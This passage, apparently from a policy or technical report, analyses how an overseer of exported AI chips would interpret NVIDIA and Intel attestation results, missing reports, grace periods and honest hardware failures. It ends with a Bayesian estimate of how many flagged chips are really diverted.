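How detailed the list is depends on its version. In version 2.0, NVIDIA combines several certificate checks into one result. Only version 3.0 separates an expired certificate from a revoked one and gives the reason for any revocation, so an overseer should insist on version 3.0. For firmware, however, version 1.0 of the remote service gave more detail. It listed the measurements that failed to match, whereas versions 2.0 and 3.0 list only success or failure. That detail could have helped identify the false alarms caused by Hopper memory repairs. If only the measurements that a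 repair alters failed to match, a repair would be a much more likely explanation than altered firmware.

The service checks three certificate chains. One authenticates the chip's report, and the other two authenticate the files of reference values that NVIDIA publishes for its driver and for the GPU's built-in firmware. A fault in either of the last two is weak evidence of a problem with the chip. If NVIDIA let the certificate on a reference file expire, every chip checked against that file could fail at once, even if no operator had done anything wrong. The list also shows whether the verifier fetched the reference files. If it didn't, the right verdict is "none", because the verifier has not compared the chip's measurements with anything.

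Revocation needs similar care. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that gives the current status of a chip's identity certificate, and a revoked identity is serious. But NVIDIA can also revoke a driver or firmware version, which is closer to a product recall, and it then tells the customer to switch to an unrevoked version. NVIDIA also raises a warning when the reason for a revocation is "CERT_HOLD", which in ordinary certificate practice means a suspension that the issuer may lift.

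Two other checks cover whether secure boot, which blocks unapproved firmware at start-up, is on and whether debugging is enabled on the chip. NVIDIA only reports these settings, so an overseer has to decide for itself how to judge a chip with debugging enabled.

### Intel's status levels

Intel grades the whole platform. Intel's *Platform TCB* defines the trusted computing base (TCB) as the components critical to the platform's security, including the processor, its firmware and its settings. When a security flaw requires a change, Intel publishes a new TCB level and gives each machine a status relative to it:

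- **UpToDate**: the machine has the latest patches and no known security advisory applies.
- **SWHardeningNeeded**: the machine has the latest patches, but the protected software running on it also needs changes.
- **ConfigurationNeeded**: the machine has the latest patches, but a hardware setting leaves it exposed.
- **OutOfDate**: the machine lacks the latest patches.
- **Revoked**: Intel no longer vouches for the platform, for example because someone has compromised its keys.

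Two further statuses combine configuration problems with one of the others. Intel's table of statuses leaves out "revoked", but Intel registers a server with several processors only after checking that the request comes from a genuine, non-revoked platform.

An overseer that treated every status except "up to date" as a violation would raise many false alarms. Under several advisories, Intel returns ConfigurationNeeded merely because hyper-threading is on, an ordinary performance setting that lets one processor core handle two tasks at once. Intel's verification data also cannot show whether the protected software contains the necessary fix, so an operator that has installed the fix may still get the same software status as one that hasn't.

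Intel's customers care about these statuses because a weakness might expose their data. An overseer should care mainly whether it would let the operator forge a report, hide the chip's location or get round a restriction on its use. Hyper-threading on the host processor probably allows none of these. A firmware flaw that exposed the chip's signing key could make every later report worthless, even one that passed all the checks.

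### Grace periods after a firmware release

On the day a manufacturer releases new firmware, almost every machine it applies to is out of date. Intel explains that immediately marking all these machines as out of date could deny service to many users who have had no chance to update. A grace period lets the old version continue to pass for a fixed time.

Intel now allows 12 months by default before a verifier applies a security update, up from about six to eight weeks under an earlier arrangement. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, a verifier that requests "early" data could apply a February 2026 update from 10 February 2026, while one on the default "standard" setting will apply it from 10 February 2027. In December 2026, a machine that has every earlier update but lacks this one is out of date for the first verifier and up to date for the second. A verifier can also choose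 a baseline between the two by requesting the data for a particular past update by number, as Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*.

If a licence condition required "up-to-date firmware" without naming the baseline, two honest verifiers could disagree for a year about whether the same chip complied.

NVIDIA's attestation service compares a GPU's measurements with the reference values for its installed driver and firmware versions, so an old version appears to pass until NVIDIA revokes it. The verdict includes the version numbers. With those, an overseer that wanted a grace period for updating AI chips could set a minimum version in its own policy and a deadline for operators to reach it.

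The grace period seems to fit better in the overseer's policy than in the verifier's. Under Intel's default, the verifier reports a machine as up to date even when Intel knows of a newer patch, so the overseer can't tell that machine from a fully patched one. If the verifier reported the firmware's real age, the overseer could decide how long to tolerate it, shortening the grace period for a flaw that allowed forged reports and keeping it unchanged for a minor one.

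Grace periods also give the verifier time to find its own mistakes. Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel disclosed in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that Intel's verification data had been "over-enforcing" an update since mid-May 2025. Some machines needed a start-up firmware update to get the best status, when a simpler update to the running system should have been enough. The error affected only verifiers that had asked for early data, and Intel planned a first correction for 8 August. For nearly three months, a strict overseer using that data could have blamed operators for Intel's error.

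Errors can also make a policy too lenient. Intel found that its verification library sometimes omitted security advisories from the list it gives for a machine, though the statuses it reported were correct. Intel fixed the fault in late 2025. One of Intel's sample policies rejects any machine whose list includes a forbidden advisory, so it would have passed a machine if the library had omitted that advisory.

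Even a short policy is easy to misread. One of Intel's sample policies accepts a machine if its patches are current or if its TCB date is less than seven months old. A comment in the code says both conditions must hold, but the policy language treats them as alternatives, as does Intel's description of the policy. An overseer that followed the comment would allow no grace period. The date rule also ignores the machine's status, so it would accept a revoked machine with a recent date unless an earlier check rejected it. An overseer should run test cases through its policy before applying it.

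### What the standards provide for a report that never comes

The checks described so far need a report. When none arrives, Birkholz and colleagues have the relying party assume by default that the device is not compliant until it receives a satisfactory verdict. They also let whoever writes the policy decide when a report or verdict is too old. They don't suggest a number of hours or days, which is reasonable in an architecture meant to cover both bank servers and Bluetooth speakers.

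Voit and colleagues go slightly further with a sample procedure that starts an appraisal when new evidence arrives or a timer expires. If the timer expires without fresh signed evidence, the verifier skips every check and issues a verdict containing no claims. A device that sends nothing therefore gets an empty verdict rather than a contraindicated one, which is the right result for a missing report.

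The rest of the procedure is less helpful to an overseer. The draft doesn't define how long the timer should run or how a verdict expires. One passage calls an empty verdict valid, but the data format requires at least one entry, so a verifier would have to send something like a single code 0 instead. The procedure also sends the verdict to the device, so if a chip has stopped answering, the verdict would go to the operator's site and the overseer might never see it.

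A later step in the draft could also make missing and invalid reports hard to tell apart. When the relying party checks a verdict passed on by the device, a wrong nonce or a bad signature leads to the same empty result as a verdict that is too old. An overseer could not tell a slow network from a possible forgery using that result alone, so it should keep the result of each failed check in its own log.

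Birkholz and colleagues do describe one timer, a "watchdog" in a protected part of the device, that forces a reboot if it stops receiving fresh verdicts that the device is healthy. It is meant to rescue machines from malware that blocks updates. On an AI chip, a watchdog would interrupt work during any long network fault, and a smuggled chip would reboot but remain in the smuggler's data centre.

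The overseer therefore has to keep the clock itself. It needs the registry's list of chips that should report, the time of each chip's last valid report, the normal interval between reports and an allowance for retries. A report is missing when:

time since the last valid report > reporting interval + allowance

With daily reports and a 12-hour allowance, a chip whose last valid report came at 09:00 on Monday becomes overdue at 21:00 on Tuesday. The deadline should apply only if the verifier took the steps required of it. If the verifier starts each exchange by sending a nonce, its log should show that it sent one, and it should send a new nonce with every retry. If the log shows that it sent no request, the verifier is responsible for the missed deadline.

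The overseer can also reduce the number of outside services that must be working when a check runs. Intel offers a local version of the NVIDIA GPU verifier, which doesn't need a live response from NVIDIA's attestation service but still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status. For its own processors, Intel forbids production systems from fetching verification data live for each check and requires them to keep a stored copy.

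A late report is a different problem from a missing one. In one method Birkholz and colleagues describe, a central service sends out an identifier for the current period, and each device includes it in its report. They recommend that the verifier accept several recent identifiers so that it doesn't reject good reports that arrive late. If the identifier changes every ten minutes and messages can lag by half an hour, the verifier needs to accept about the last three. Accepting fewer would cause false alarms on slow connections, while accepting many more would let an operator submit older reports as new.

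When a silent chip starts reporting again, its first valid report shows, at best, its state at about that time. The measurements may be older than the report, because Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may take measurements when it starts, store them, and sign them much later once it has a connection. A nonce shows only when the chip signed its report, not when it took the measurements. A chip that was silent for three weeks and now passes every check could have spent those weeks in another building, so the overseer shouldn't delete the gap from the chip's record.

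### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes the verifier can't complete a check, for example because it can't reach the service that lists revoked certificates. A policy "fails open" if it then lets the device pass, and "fails closed" if it refuses the device. Intel's sample policies fail closed because they start from "not matched" and change that result only if a condition holds. But Intel also lets a verifier accept verification data after its expiry date, which is one way to fail open.

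Suppose 100,000 chips each report once a day, at evenly spread times, and the manufacturer's attestation service goes down for six hours. About 25,000 reports get no verdict. If the policy fails closed and doesn't retry, the overseer gets a flag for each one. Nearly all the flags will be false alarms, and any real violation among them will be hard to find. If the policy fails open, it passes those reports without checking them.

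Failing open is riskier when the operator can cause the failure. For example, a verifier running on the operator's own network may have to contact NVIDIA to check whether a chip's certificate has been revoked. If the policy treats no response as a pass, a chip with a revoked certificate will keep passing for as long as the operator blocks that connection. Failing closed removes the incentive to block it, but gives operators on unreliable networks more flags to explain.

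A reasonable middle course is for the verdict to fail closed while the response fails open for a limited time. When the service is down, the verifier records "none" for all 25,000 chips, nobody penalises the operators, and the verifier retries. Chips that pass on the retry need no further attention. For those that don't, the overseer can rely on the last valid report for a few more days and then begin an inquiry. The drawback is that this also delays the inquiry when a smuggler is responsible. The right length for the delay depends on how often harmless faults last that long, which must be judged from operating records rather than the standards.

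### A worked policy for eight cases

The table below applies the AR4SI tiers to eight situations an overseer of exported AI chips might face. No agency or company has adopted it, and the seven-day limit for unknown firmware is illustrative. The table gives a verdict for each situation but doesn't specify how the overseer should respond.

| Case | Verdict | Reason | Evidence that would change it |
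|---|---|---|---|
| One missed deadline | None | The verifier has no signed content to judge. | A valid report on retry makes it affirming. A firewall rule that blocks the verifier would be evidence of tampering. |
| Site-wide silence | None for every chip, logged as one event | A single fault in the power, the network or the verifier's service can silence a whole site. | An internet provider's record of an outage supports a benign failure. Normal traffic from the same building counts against one. |
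| Expired certificate | Warning | The signature still matches and the manufacturer has not withdrawn the key. | A renewed certificate makes it affirming. A bad signature makes it contraindicated. |
| Revoked key | Contraindicated | Somebody else may have the key, so a signature no longer identifies the chip. | A temporary hold reduces it to a warning. An inspector can confirm the chip's serial number but cannot make the key trustworthy again. |
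| Firmware one version old | Affirming, or a warning if the new version fixes a security flaw | The manufacturer still supports the old version. | Proof that the flaw allows forged reports makes it contraindicated, as does revocation of the old version. |
| Unknown firmware | Warning for up to seven days, then contraindicated | The cause may be altered firmware, a repair or a gap in the reference values. | If the manufacturer recognises the measurement, it becomes affirming. If the manufacturer disowns it, it becomes contraindicated at once. |
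| Debug mode switched on | Contraindicated | Debugging tools may let someone change what the chip runs or reports. | A repair notice filed beforehand supports a benign cause. A fresh report with debugging off makes later verdicts affirming. |
| One chip identity answering from two places | Contraindicated for both | One chip cannot be close to two distant landmarks at the same moment. | Enough time between the replies to ship the chip suggests a move. A wrong landmark position or registry entry suggests an error in the records. |

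Some of these verdicts are disputable. The AR4SI draft doesn't settle whether an expired certificate counts as a failed cryptographic check. A strict reader might decide that it does and assign it code 99, which would make it contraindicated. A warning seems fairer if the signature is valid, because expiry doesn't give anyone else access to the key. The verifier should also check which certificate has expired, because the operator can't renew one that belongs to an NVIDIA reference file.

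The draft is harsher than the table on unknown firmware. It has a contraindicated code for hardware or firmware that the verifier doesn't recognise but should. Deciding what the verifier should recognise is difficult. The repaired Hopper GPUs, for example, had unfamiliar but legitimate measurements. A short warning period gives the manufacturer time to answer, but it should have a fixed limit so that an operator with altered firmware can't keep asking for more time.

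The most likely reason for a chip to be in debug mode may well be innocent, such as a technician forgetting to switch it off after a repair. Debug mode still deserves the worst tier, "contraindicated", because it casts doubt on the rest of the report. A policy should explain that this label means the overseer can't rely on what the chip reports about itself, and doesn't imply that the operator has done something wrong. Otherwise, an official who sees the word in a log may well read it as an accusation.

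To detect one identity in two places, a verifier has to keep a record of where and when each identity last answered and compare every new report with it. Suppose an identity registered in Dublin answers a landmark there in 2 milliseconds one way, and in the same minute answers a landmark in Singapore just as quickly. By the fibre formula, each reply comes from within 400 km of its landmark, but the cities are about 11,000 km apart. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal would take about 37 milliseconds to travel between them. The most likely explanation is that someone has copied the chip's key. Both reports could have valid signatures, fresh nonces and approved firmware, so a verifier that judged them separately would pass both. Comparing them won't show which machine has the real chip, so the overseer would have to send someone to look at the one in Dublin.

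## Operating records of honest failures in chips, networks and attestation software

How long an overseer should wait before asking about a chip that has stopped reporting depends on how long innocent faults usually last. Operators of large GPU clusters have published a good deal about their breakdowns since 2025, but they count interrupted training jobs, error codes, repair tickets and replaced parts. None of the studies below counts missed governance reports, so their figures are only proxies, though they mostly come from real AI chips. A GPU can ruin a training run and still sign a valid report a minute later, and a chip behind a dead network cable may be computing normally but unable to report.

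### How often GPUs break

The replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite appears to come from Delta, a system at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 of Delta's A100 GPUs over 895 days and 608 of its newer H100s over 146 days. Staff replaced four A100s and two H100s, or 0.45% a year across both groups combined. The rate for the H100s alone was about 0.8% a year, but two replacements are too few to establish a trend.

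Faults that don't end in a replacement are far more common. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs, a newer model than the H100. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate on a cluster of thousands of GPUs from 2% to 0.1%. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) recorded 8 hardware failures and 50 recoverable incidents among 128 second-hand V100s over a year.

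Converting these figures to a common unit makes them easier to compare:

| Record | What it counted | Events per 1,000 chips a month |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Replaced H100s | 0.7 |
| *DumpsterCluster* | Hardware failures | 5 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions to a training job | 9 |
| Lablup | Failures of several kinds | 18 |
| IBM, as relayed by *ReviveMoE* | Hardware failures | 20 to 50 |
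| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* | Hardware failures, after improvements | 30 |

The conversion assumes that a month has 30 days, that each Meta server has eight GPUs, and that the percentages in the last two rows refer to single GPUs. If those percentages refer to eight-GPU servers instead, the second-to-last row falls to about 3 to 6 and the last row to about 4. A data centre with 1,000 chips should therefore expect from a handful to about 50 faults a month.

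An older, often-quoted figure from Meta falls inside this range. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, or about 14 on the same scale. Meta's newer job had a lower rate, but that rate doesn't hold even for Meta's own larger jobs. Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate with 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes, whereas scaling up the 32,000-GPU rate would give about one every 50 minutes. An overseer should be wary of applying one fleet's failure rate to another.

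An overseer should allow for more failures at new sites. At the 2% daily rate of the BlueLM cluster's early days, 1,000 units would have had 20 failures a day, compared with one a day at its later rate. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on newly introduced accelerators, also reports disruptions so frequent that part of the cluster was always unavailable. Recently exported chips would often be in this early phase, so an overseer that judged them by a mature cluster's record would be too suspicious.

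Faults also cluster on particular machines. Three of the 63 servers in Lablup's cluster accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. A server that repeatedly goes silent may simply be faulty, in which case its repair tickets should show the same history.

### How many faults would stop a report, and for how long

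Most of the faults in these records would leave a chip able to report. Of Lablup's 17 failures, ten were faults in the links between GPUs or problems such as slow performance. Only four would clearly have stopped a report: two servers that nobody could reach over the network and two GPUs that lost their internal connection to their server. If all eight GPUs in each unreachable server stopped reporting, the four failures affected 18 chips in 55 days. For a fleet of 1,000, that is about 20 chips a month, mostly in groups of eight. This estimate rests on only four events, but it is closer to what an overseer needs than the replacement rate is.

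Larger datasets suggest a similar or somewhat smaller share. Operating system kernel crashes, reboots and server maintenance caused about 18% of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classify. Lablup also reproduces a breakdown of faults from ByteDance clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. Unreachable machines make up 6% of those faults and dropped GPUs 2%.

When one GPU in an eight-GPU server drops out, the server keeps running, so the other seven can still report, and NVIDIA's driver logs error code 79. Seven chips would also report if someone had removed the eighth and sold it. The error code helps distinguish the two cases, but it is stored in a log on the operator's own machine.

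Most interruptions are short. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's H100 servers were available 99.3% of the time and averaged 292 hours between errors, which implies about two hours out of service per error. Recovery times varied widely. One H100 server was down for two minutes while it rebooted, another took 19 hours to recover from a memory error, and an A100 server took 23 hours after the control processor on one of its GPUs failed. The long recoveries include time spent "draining", when a server finishes its existing jobs but accepts no new ones. A draining server is still switched on, so its healthy GPUs could presumably report for much of that time.

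The deadline filters out most of these faults. Take the earlier example of daily reports with a 12-hour allowance, and suppose that chips report at evenly spread times and retry as soon as they can. An outage of up to 12 hours then makes no chip overdue. For an outage of L hours, where L is between 12 and 36, the share of affected chips that become overdue is:

(L − 12) / 24

A two-hour reboot causes no missing reports, and a 24-hour outage causes them for half the chips it affects. The small number of long repairs therefore matters most to the overseer, but the published data on these are the weakest. Salpekar and colleagues report that a job on 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes to resume, often on a standby server, but the broken server may be out for much longer. *ReviveMoE* notes that many of IBM's failures needed repair by the vendor, which could take a chip out of the building.

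It is also unclear how often a restart is enough. *Leto* (2026) cites two very different figures for the share of training failures that cleared when engineers restarted the job on the same hardware: 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Restarting a job is a milder step than rebooting a server. An overseer can reasonably ask an operator to try a restart first, but shouldn't be suspicious if the restart doesn't fix the problem.

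### Networks, power and planned maintenance

The opening example had 40 silent chips in five servers, possibly behind one failed switch. Such a failure should be rare at any one site. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production figures from Alibaba, where 0.051% of the switches that connect a rack's servers crash or suffer a critical error each month. A site with 1,000 chips and 40 behind each switch has 25 switches, so at Alibaba's rate one would fail about every six and a half years. An overseer watching 100,000 chips, with 2,500 such switches, would see about one failure a month.

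Alibaba connects each server to two switches, so that losing one doesn't cut the server off. An operator with the same design could not blame a single broken switch for five silent servers. Alibaba's figure also leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as a misconfigured firewall or an unplugged cable.

These switches may not carry the attestation reports. Lablup's cluster has three physically separate networks, for computation, storage and management. If reports leave through the management network, a fault in the computation network could halt training without stopping the reports. A fault in the management network could stop the reports without halting training, and published studies of training failures would be unlikely to count it. An overseer that wants to use network statistics should first ask each operator which network carries the reports.

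Whole sites also go silent, usually for planned work. *Evaluating Forecasting Techniques for Hardware Errors on a Large-scale HPC System* (2026) covers Theta, a US supercomputer with 4,392 processor nodes that ran from 2017 to 2023. Theta was down for about 5.33% of its life, in 179 scheduled and 24 unscheduled outages. The outages averaged roughly 14 or 15 hours, and most lasted less than a day. Theta used ordinary processors, so its downtime is only an analogy for an AI data centre. The ratio of scheduled to unscheduled outages is still useful, because an operator can announce planned work in advance. If an operator files a notice on Friday that a hall will be off on Monday, the overseer can expect the silence and check that it ends on time.

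Power and cooling faults are harder to predict. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes 13% of repair tickets from a ByteDance cluster with more than 1,000 GPUs to faults in the building or its environment, 41% to hardware and 46% to software. A ticket can cover one overheated GPU or a whole room, so these shares don't show how many chips stopped at once.

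Records from inside data centres also can't show how often a site loses its outside connection. A cut undersea cable, a cloud provider's outage or a government-ordered internet shutdown could stop every controlled chip in a region from reporting while the chips kept computing. Any of these would also affect other customers and networks, so an overseer can check them for the same interruption. A shutdown is the most awkward case under a treaty, because the government that ordered it may also operate the chips. Independent evidence of the shutdown would explain the missing reports, but it wouldn't show that the chips had stayed where they were.

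### Chips that are lawfully offline

New chips in transit or storage, spares on a shelf and units on their way to a repair centre can all go months without sending an attestation, even when there is no fault.

Spares are the easiest group to estimate. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers, or 24 GPUs, in reserve, and the operators of *DumpsterCluster* provided 10% extra capacity. Cui and colleagues calculate that a large job on hardware like Delta's would need about 5% extra to be available 99.9% of the time. A data centre with 1,000 working chips might therefore have another 50 to 100 in reserve. Some would be switched on and ready to take over, so they could report like any other chip. An overseer could require the operator to switch on and connect the rest at set intervals. This would take some electricity and labour, but the operator could no longer excuse a chip's indefinite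 silence by saying it is a spare.

When Delta's staff replaced a failed H100, the old chip would have stopped reporting for good and an unfamiliar one would have started. If nobody updates the chip registry, the overseer sees one missing chip and one unregistered chip. A swap meant to hide a diversion would look the same. The manufacturer's return record, with both serial numbers, is much better evidence than the operator's word, because the manufacturer should have the old chip.

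An overseer needs firmer proof that a chip has been retired than an operator's statement that it is scrap, even if that is a reasonable description of a six-year-old GPU. *DumpsterCluster* shows that such chips can still be useful, reporting that second-hand V100s, which cost $60 each, served a language model with 70 billion parameters. A chip that leaves service should therefore have a record of its destruction or a new registered owner. Deleting its registry entry because it is old would make it easy for a smuggler to avoid accounting for it.

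Air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks, would miss every deadline by design. *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge* (Sturmann and Peters, 2025) lists limited connectivity among the practical obstacles to attestation, though it refers to small remote devices rather than AI data centres. An overseer that licenses chips for an air-gapped site should write a different check into the licence, such as a physical inventory. Otherwise it will receive no attestation every day, whether or not anything is wrong, and will probably learn to ignore the silence.

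### Faults in the attestation service

Attestation can fail even when the chips and networks are working, and some of these failures clear up with a retry. When a GPU's measurements don't match the reference values, NVIDIA tells users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and run the check again, and to stop using the device only if the mismatch persists. For errors on the local machine, it suggests rebooting the virtual machine. An overseer should allow time for these steps before treating a mismatch as anomalous.

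Expired certificates can be hard to fix. If the certificate on a file of reference values has expired, NVIDIA advises updating to a newer driver or firmware version. If the GPU's own certificate has expired or is invalid, NVIDIA advises finding a replacement. The operator may therefore have no way to renew the GPU's certificate, and a chip could fail every later check even if nobody has tampered with it. An overseer would need to agree on another way to identify such chips or accept their removal from service.

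The Hopper memory repair, which makes healthy GPUs fail attestation, is the best-documented false alarm on AI chips. NVIDIA's advisory lists five affected driver versions and says that versions 550.127.05 and later handle repaired chips correctly. It doesn't say how many GPUs were affected, so we can't calculate a failure rate. It says the repair happens during diagnostics, before a customer would return a faulty GPU. Whoever ran the diagnostics should know which chips they repaired, and the overseer could compare that list with the chips that failed attestation. A failure on an unrepaired chip, or on a repaired chip with a fixed driver, would need another explanation.

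Changes to the verifier can also make an unchanged chip fail. Until 5 December 2024, NVIDIA's attestation service passed pre-release drivers even though their reference files carried a certificate on hold. From that date, it failed them unless the user's software sent an opt-in instruction. The hold in this case marks a driver as pre-release and doesn't suggest that anyone has compromised a key. NVIDIA later announced that its attestation services would require an API key, a credential that identifies the customer's software, from 15 August 2025. If an operator missed the notice, all its checks would fail from that day.

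An overseer can easily diagnose these failures by keeping the verifier's release notes and comparing the release dates with the dates of failures across all operators.

Verifier outages are similar, but they end without anyone updating anything. On 10 June 2025, NVIDIA reported problems with NGC, the cloud platform whose status page also covers its attestation, reference-value and certificate-status services. The incident lasted 2 hours and 40 minutes, from 08:40 to 11:20 Pacific time. NVIDIA referred to "NGC services" in general and did not say that attestation failed, so the incident suggests a plausible length for a verifier outage but is not a confirmed case. Getting the check from Intel would not have avoided the risk, because Intel's GPU checks depend on NVIDIA's service.

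NVIDIA (2025) offers a free version of its attestation services for research and development "AS-IS" and outside its Enterprise Support. An overseer shouldn't make a legal deadline depend on a service offered on those terms. The overseer would need an agreement that covers uptime and gives it access to the outage logs.

### False alarms in Keylime

Evidence on false alarms from routine updates comes from systems other than AI chips. Keylime is an open-source system that checks whether servers are running approved software. It follows the same steps as GPU attestation, but it measures files as the operating system uses them, and a separate security chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), signs the measurements. If Keylime's verifier finds a server untrustworthy, it sends a revocation notice.

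In a 2025 experiment with Keylime, Ruffin and colleagues showed that unexpected operating system updates made attestation fail on servers that nobody had attacked, according to *PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on a related attestation method. An update replaces a program file, and the new file's digest isn't in a policy written before the update. The verifier therefore treats the new file as unknown, just as it would treat malware.

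The remedy was to generate the policy dynamically, so the approved list could keep up with legitimate updates. According to *PRA-TLS*, this mitigates the problem but still requires continuous online monitoring. For exported chips, the manufacturer or the overseer would have to supply the new entries, ideally before the update reached any machine. If the operator's own update server supplied them, the operator could approve altered software by publishing it as an update.

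Ruffin and colleagues also found five weaknesses that let an attacker avoid detection, so the same system could reject an honest server and pass a compromised one. Their experiment is good evidence for how updates cause false alarms, but it can't be used to estimate a rate for AI chips. Keylime checks a large and changing set of files on an ordinary server, whereas NVIDIA's service checks a GPU's driver and firmware, which presumably change much less often. In June 2025, Sturmann and Peters of Red Hat still listed system updates among the things attestation tools needed to handle better.

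### Which records could prove the cause

An operator with good monitoring can often show which machine failed. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in training jobs to test a diagnostic tool, which identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. But the tool's data are held only temporarily in the server's main memory, so an operator would have to save copies to show them to an overseer a month later.

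Warning signs before a fault are useful but unreliable. Sun and colleagues built Falcon, a system that predicts GPU failures from temperature, power use and error counts. In tests it gave a warning before 80% of overheating faults but only 33% of one class of memory error. A temperature that climbed for a day before a GPU stopped reporting therefore supports the operator's claim that it failed, but the fault may be real even if the log shows nothing unusual. The monitoring data also had gaps. ByteDance sampled its GPUs every minute, but some readings were missing and some optional counters disappeared for days. Those gaps are probably the nearest published equivalent to a missed report, though a GPU with one missing counter can still be sending all the others.

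The proxies are weakest for the longest-lasting causes. The downtime figures come from Theta, a retired machine without AI chips, Alibaba's switch failures may have occurred on a network that doesn't carry attestation reports, and the spare-capacity figures don't show how many spares are switched off. The table below combines the measured figures with judgements about what each cause would look like to an overseer.

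| Benign cause | Share of chips affected | Usual duration | Do chips fail together? | Record that could prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server crash or dropped GPU | 18 of 504 in 55 days, from Lablup's four events | Minutes to about a day | Often all eight in a server | Driver error log and repair ticket |
| GPU replacement | About 0.8% of H100s a year on Delta | Permanent for the old chip | Rarely | Manufacturer's return record with serial numbers |
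| Rack switch failure | 0.051% of switches a month at Alibaba | No good figure | Yes, unless servers have a second switch | Switch log and network diagram |
| Planned maintenance | Whole site, 5.33% of the time on Theta including unplanned outages | Mostly under a day | Yes | Notice filed beforehand |
| Power or cooling fault | 13% of ByteDance's tickets, chips not counted | No good figure | Often a room or site | Building and utility logs |
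| Internet outage or shutdown | No good figure | No good figure | Yes, across a site or region | Network provider's records and other customers' outages |
| Storage, transit or reserve | Perhaps 5–10% of capacity for spares | Weeks or months | By shipment or storeroom | Registry entry and physical count |
| Verifier outage | Every chip due to report at the time | Under three hours in NVIDIA's June 2025 incident | Yes, across operators | Verifier's own logs |
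| Change to the verifier's rules | Every chip with the affected setup | Until the operator adapts | Yes, from a known date | Release notes |
| Repair or update that changes measurements | No published count | Until the driver or policy catches up | Yes, if they share a driver or update | Repair list and version numbers |

The operator holds many of the records in the last column and could write a false ticket or edit a log to imitate a fault. Records from others, such as a manufacturer's return record or a network provider's outage report, are therefore stronger evidence. A maintenance notice filed before the chips stop sending attestations commits the operator to an explanation in advance, so it is also stronger evidence than a ticket produced three weeks afterwards, which could have been written to fit what happened.

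## The statistics of false alarms

If 1% of honest chips go silent in a given month, it is tempting to conclude that a silent chip is 99% likely to be a smuggled one. That is wrong, because honest chips are usually so numerous that 1% of them can outnumber all the smuggled ones. To work out how worrying a missing report is, an overseer needs three quantities:

- the base rate (b), which is the share of all registered chips that someone has diverted;
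- the detection probability (d), which is the share of diverted chips that the overseer's rule flags;
- the false-alarm rate (f), which is the share of honest chips that the same rule flags.

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines them:

share of flags that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b × d is the share of all chips that are diverted and flagged, and (1 − b) × f is the share that are flagged but not diverted.

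### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody seems to have published error rates for missing reports from AI chips. An overseer has 100,000 chips in its registry, and smugglers have diverted 200 of them, a base rate of 0.2%. The overseer flags every chip that stops reporting during a 30-day period. This flags 95% of the diverted chips and 1% of the chips that haven't been diverted. The 1% is a guess, but it seems reasonable given Lablup's records, in which about 2% of chips a month had a fault that would have stopped a report at least briefly.

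The overseer then asks the operators for proof that their silent chips are still on site. Suppose this clears 95% of the chips that haven't been diverted, and also 20% of those that have, because some smugglers send convincing fake proof.

| Stage | Honest chips | Diverted chips | Share that are diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the registry | 99,800 | 200 | 0.2% |
| Silent within 30 days | 998 | 190 | 16% |
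| Still unexplained after the request for proof | About 50 | 152 | 75% |

After the first step, about five flags in six are false alarms, so penalising operators at that point would mostly punish honest ones. After the request for proof, three flags in four are real. CSET recommends a sequence of this kind, as do Avellar and Grunewald, with cheap remote checks first and then inspections of the chips that look suspicious.

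The request for proof also wrongly clears 38 diverted chips. Another 10 never went silent, so the overseer misses 48 of the 200. About 4% of the cleared chips are diverted, roughly 19 times the rate across the registry, so the overseer shouldn't treat them as ordinary chips. They are good candidates for a later spot check.

The 20% figure for successful fakes is invented, but faked evidence is a real problem. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. People willing to deceive an inspector in person would have little trouble faking photographs, but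 a fresh signed report from the chip itself would be much harder to fake.

The other weak assumption is that honest operators can nearly always prove their case. Operators with unreliable networks may also keep poor records, so the honest operators whose chips go silent could be the least able to explain why. If the request cleared only 80% of the silent honest chips, about 200 would remain, and only 43% of the unexplained chips would be diverted.

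Real monitoring data can produce similar results. *Internet Outage Detection using Passive Analysis (Poster Abstract and Poster)* (2022) describes a system that infers from missing traffic when parts of the internet are down, and compares a week of the system's results with those of another detector, Trinocular. Taking Trinocular as correct, the system caught 84% of the downtime and wrongly marked only 0.15% of the uptime as down. But the networks were down only 0.03% of the time, so just 14% of the downtime it reported was real. Trinocular may have missed some outages, in which case the true share is higher.

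### What smuggling estimates say about the base rate

Suppose that smugglers had diverted 5,000 of the 100,000 chips instead of 200. The same rule would produce 950 false flags and 4,750 true ones, so 83% of the flags would be real instead of 16%. With these error rates, half of the flags would be real if about 1% of the chips had been diverted.

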